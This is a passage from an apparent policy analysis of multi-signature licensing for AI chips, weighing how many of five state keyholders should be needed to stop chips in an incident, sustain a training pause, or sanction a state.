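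Even experts lose keys. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, had to annul an online election. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* explains that three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the society required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could read the result. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the society then decided to require only two of the three parts.

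Keyholders can store backup copies of their keys, as Petrie recommends, though each copy gives thieves another target. In his 2025 paper, he also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft would compromise only one batch.

### Matching the rule to the use

The three uses of non-renewal need different rules because keyholders have different reasons to sign in each. In an incident, most keyholders want the same thing, and the main danger is that they misjudge the evidence. The figures above support k = 3 or k = 4. The higher number also guards against a keyholder that protects its own company, but it leads to more wrongful stops.

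In a training pause, each keyholder may be tempted to license its own training runs. Any k states acting together could do so, so k = 5 is the safest rule while the pause lasts. In a related argument about firmware approvals, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto for each major state might be desirable, because advanced AI could affect everyone's survival and all the major powers should perhaps consent to its development. They think the veto would work best if it covered only the chips used for research and development, while other chips ran finished models under the baseline.

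But k = 5 makes a pause hard to end as well as hard to break. Suppose each of the five keyholders has an independent 80% chance of signing when the agreed date arrives. All five would sign only 33% of the time, while at least three would sign 94% of the time. The keyholders could avoid this problem by signing restart licenses in advance and leaving them with a neutral state, if they trusted that state not to release them early.

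A sanction works only if k is larger than the number of keyholders who will sign for the target's chips. If the target holds a key, it will sign for its own chips, and its allies may sign too. A target that holds a key and has one ally willing to sign is therefore safe if k is 1 or 2, but can be sanctioned if k is 3 or more. At k = 5, any single keyholder could cut off any state by refusing to sign.

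| Use | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous incident | One doubtful or self-interested keyholder can prevent a stop | Few false alarms, and a stop is likely if keyholders judge independently | One mistake stops the chips |
| Training pause | Any keyholder can license its own training | Any three together can license training | No group of four can break the pause, but one keyholder can prolong it |
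| Sanction on a keyholder | Impossible, because the target signs for itself | Possible if the target has no more than one ally | Any other keyholder can impose it alone |

One response is to require different numbers of signatures for different licenses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring more signatures for major firmware updates than for small ones, and licenses could work similarly. A license for chips in small, isolated groups might need one signature, while a license for a large training cluster might need all five. This works only if chips can detect which kind of group they are in.

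The length of a license could also depend on the number of signatures. Suppose a license with four signatures lasted 90 days and one with two or three lasted a week. If two keyholders became worried about an AI system and refused to sign, the chips would keep running but move to weekly licenses as their old ones ran out. If two more keyholders then refused, the chips already on weekly licenses would stop within a week. Moving the whole fleet to weekly licenses would take up to 90 days, and any two keyholders could burden every owner with weekly renewals for no good reason.

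Neither arrangement solves the problem with sanctions. If the other keyholders can cut off one keyholder, they can cut off any of them, so a major state would probably refuse to join unless it had enough votes or allies to be safe. The states still at risk would then be those with neither a key nor a protector that holds one, and they would have good reason to buy other chips.
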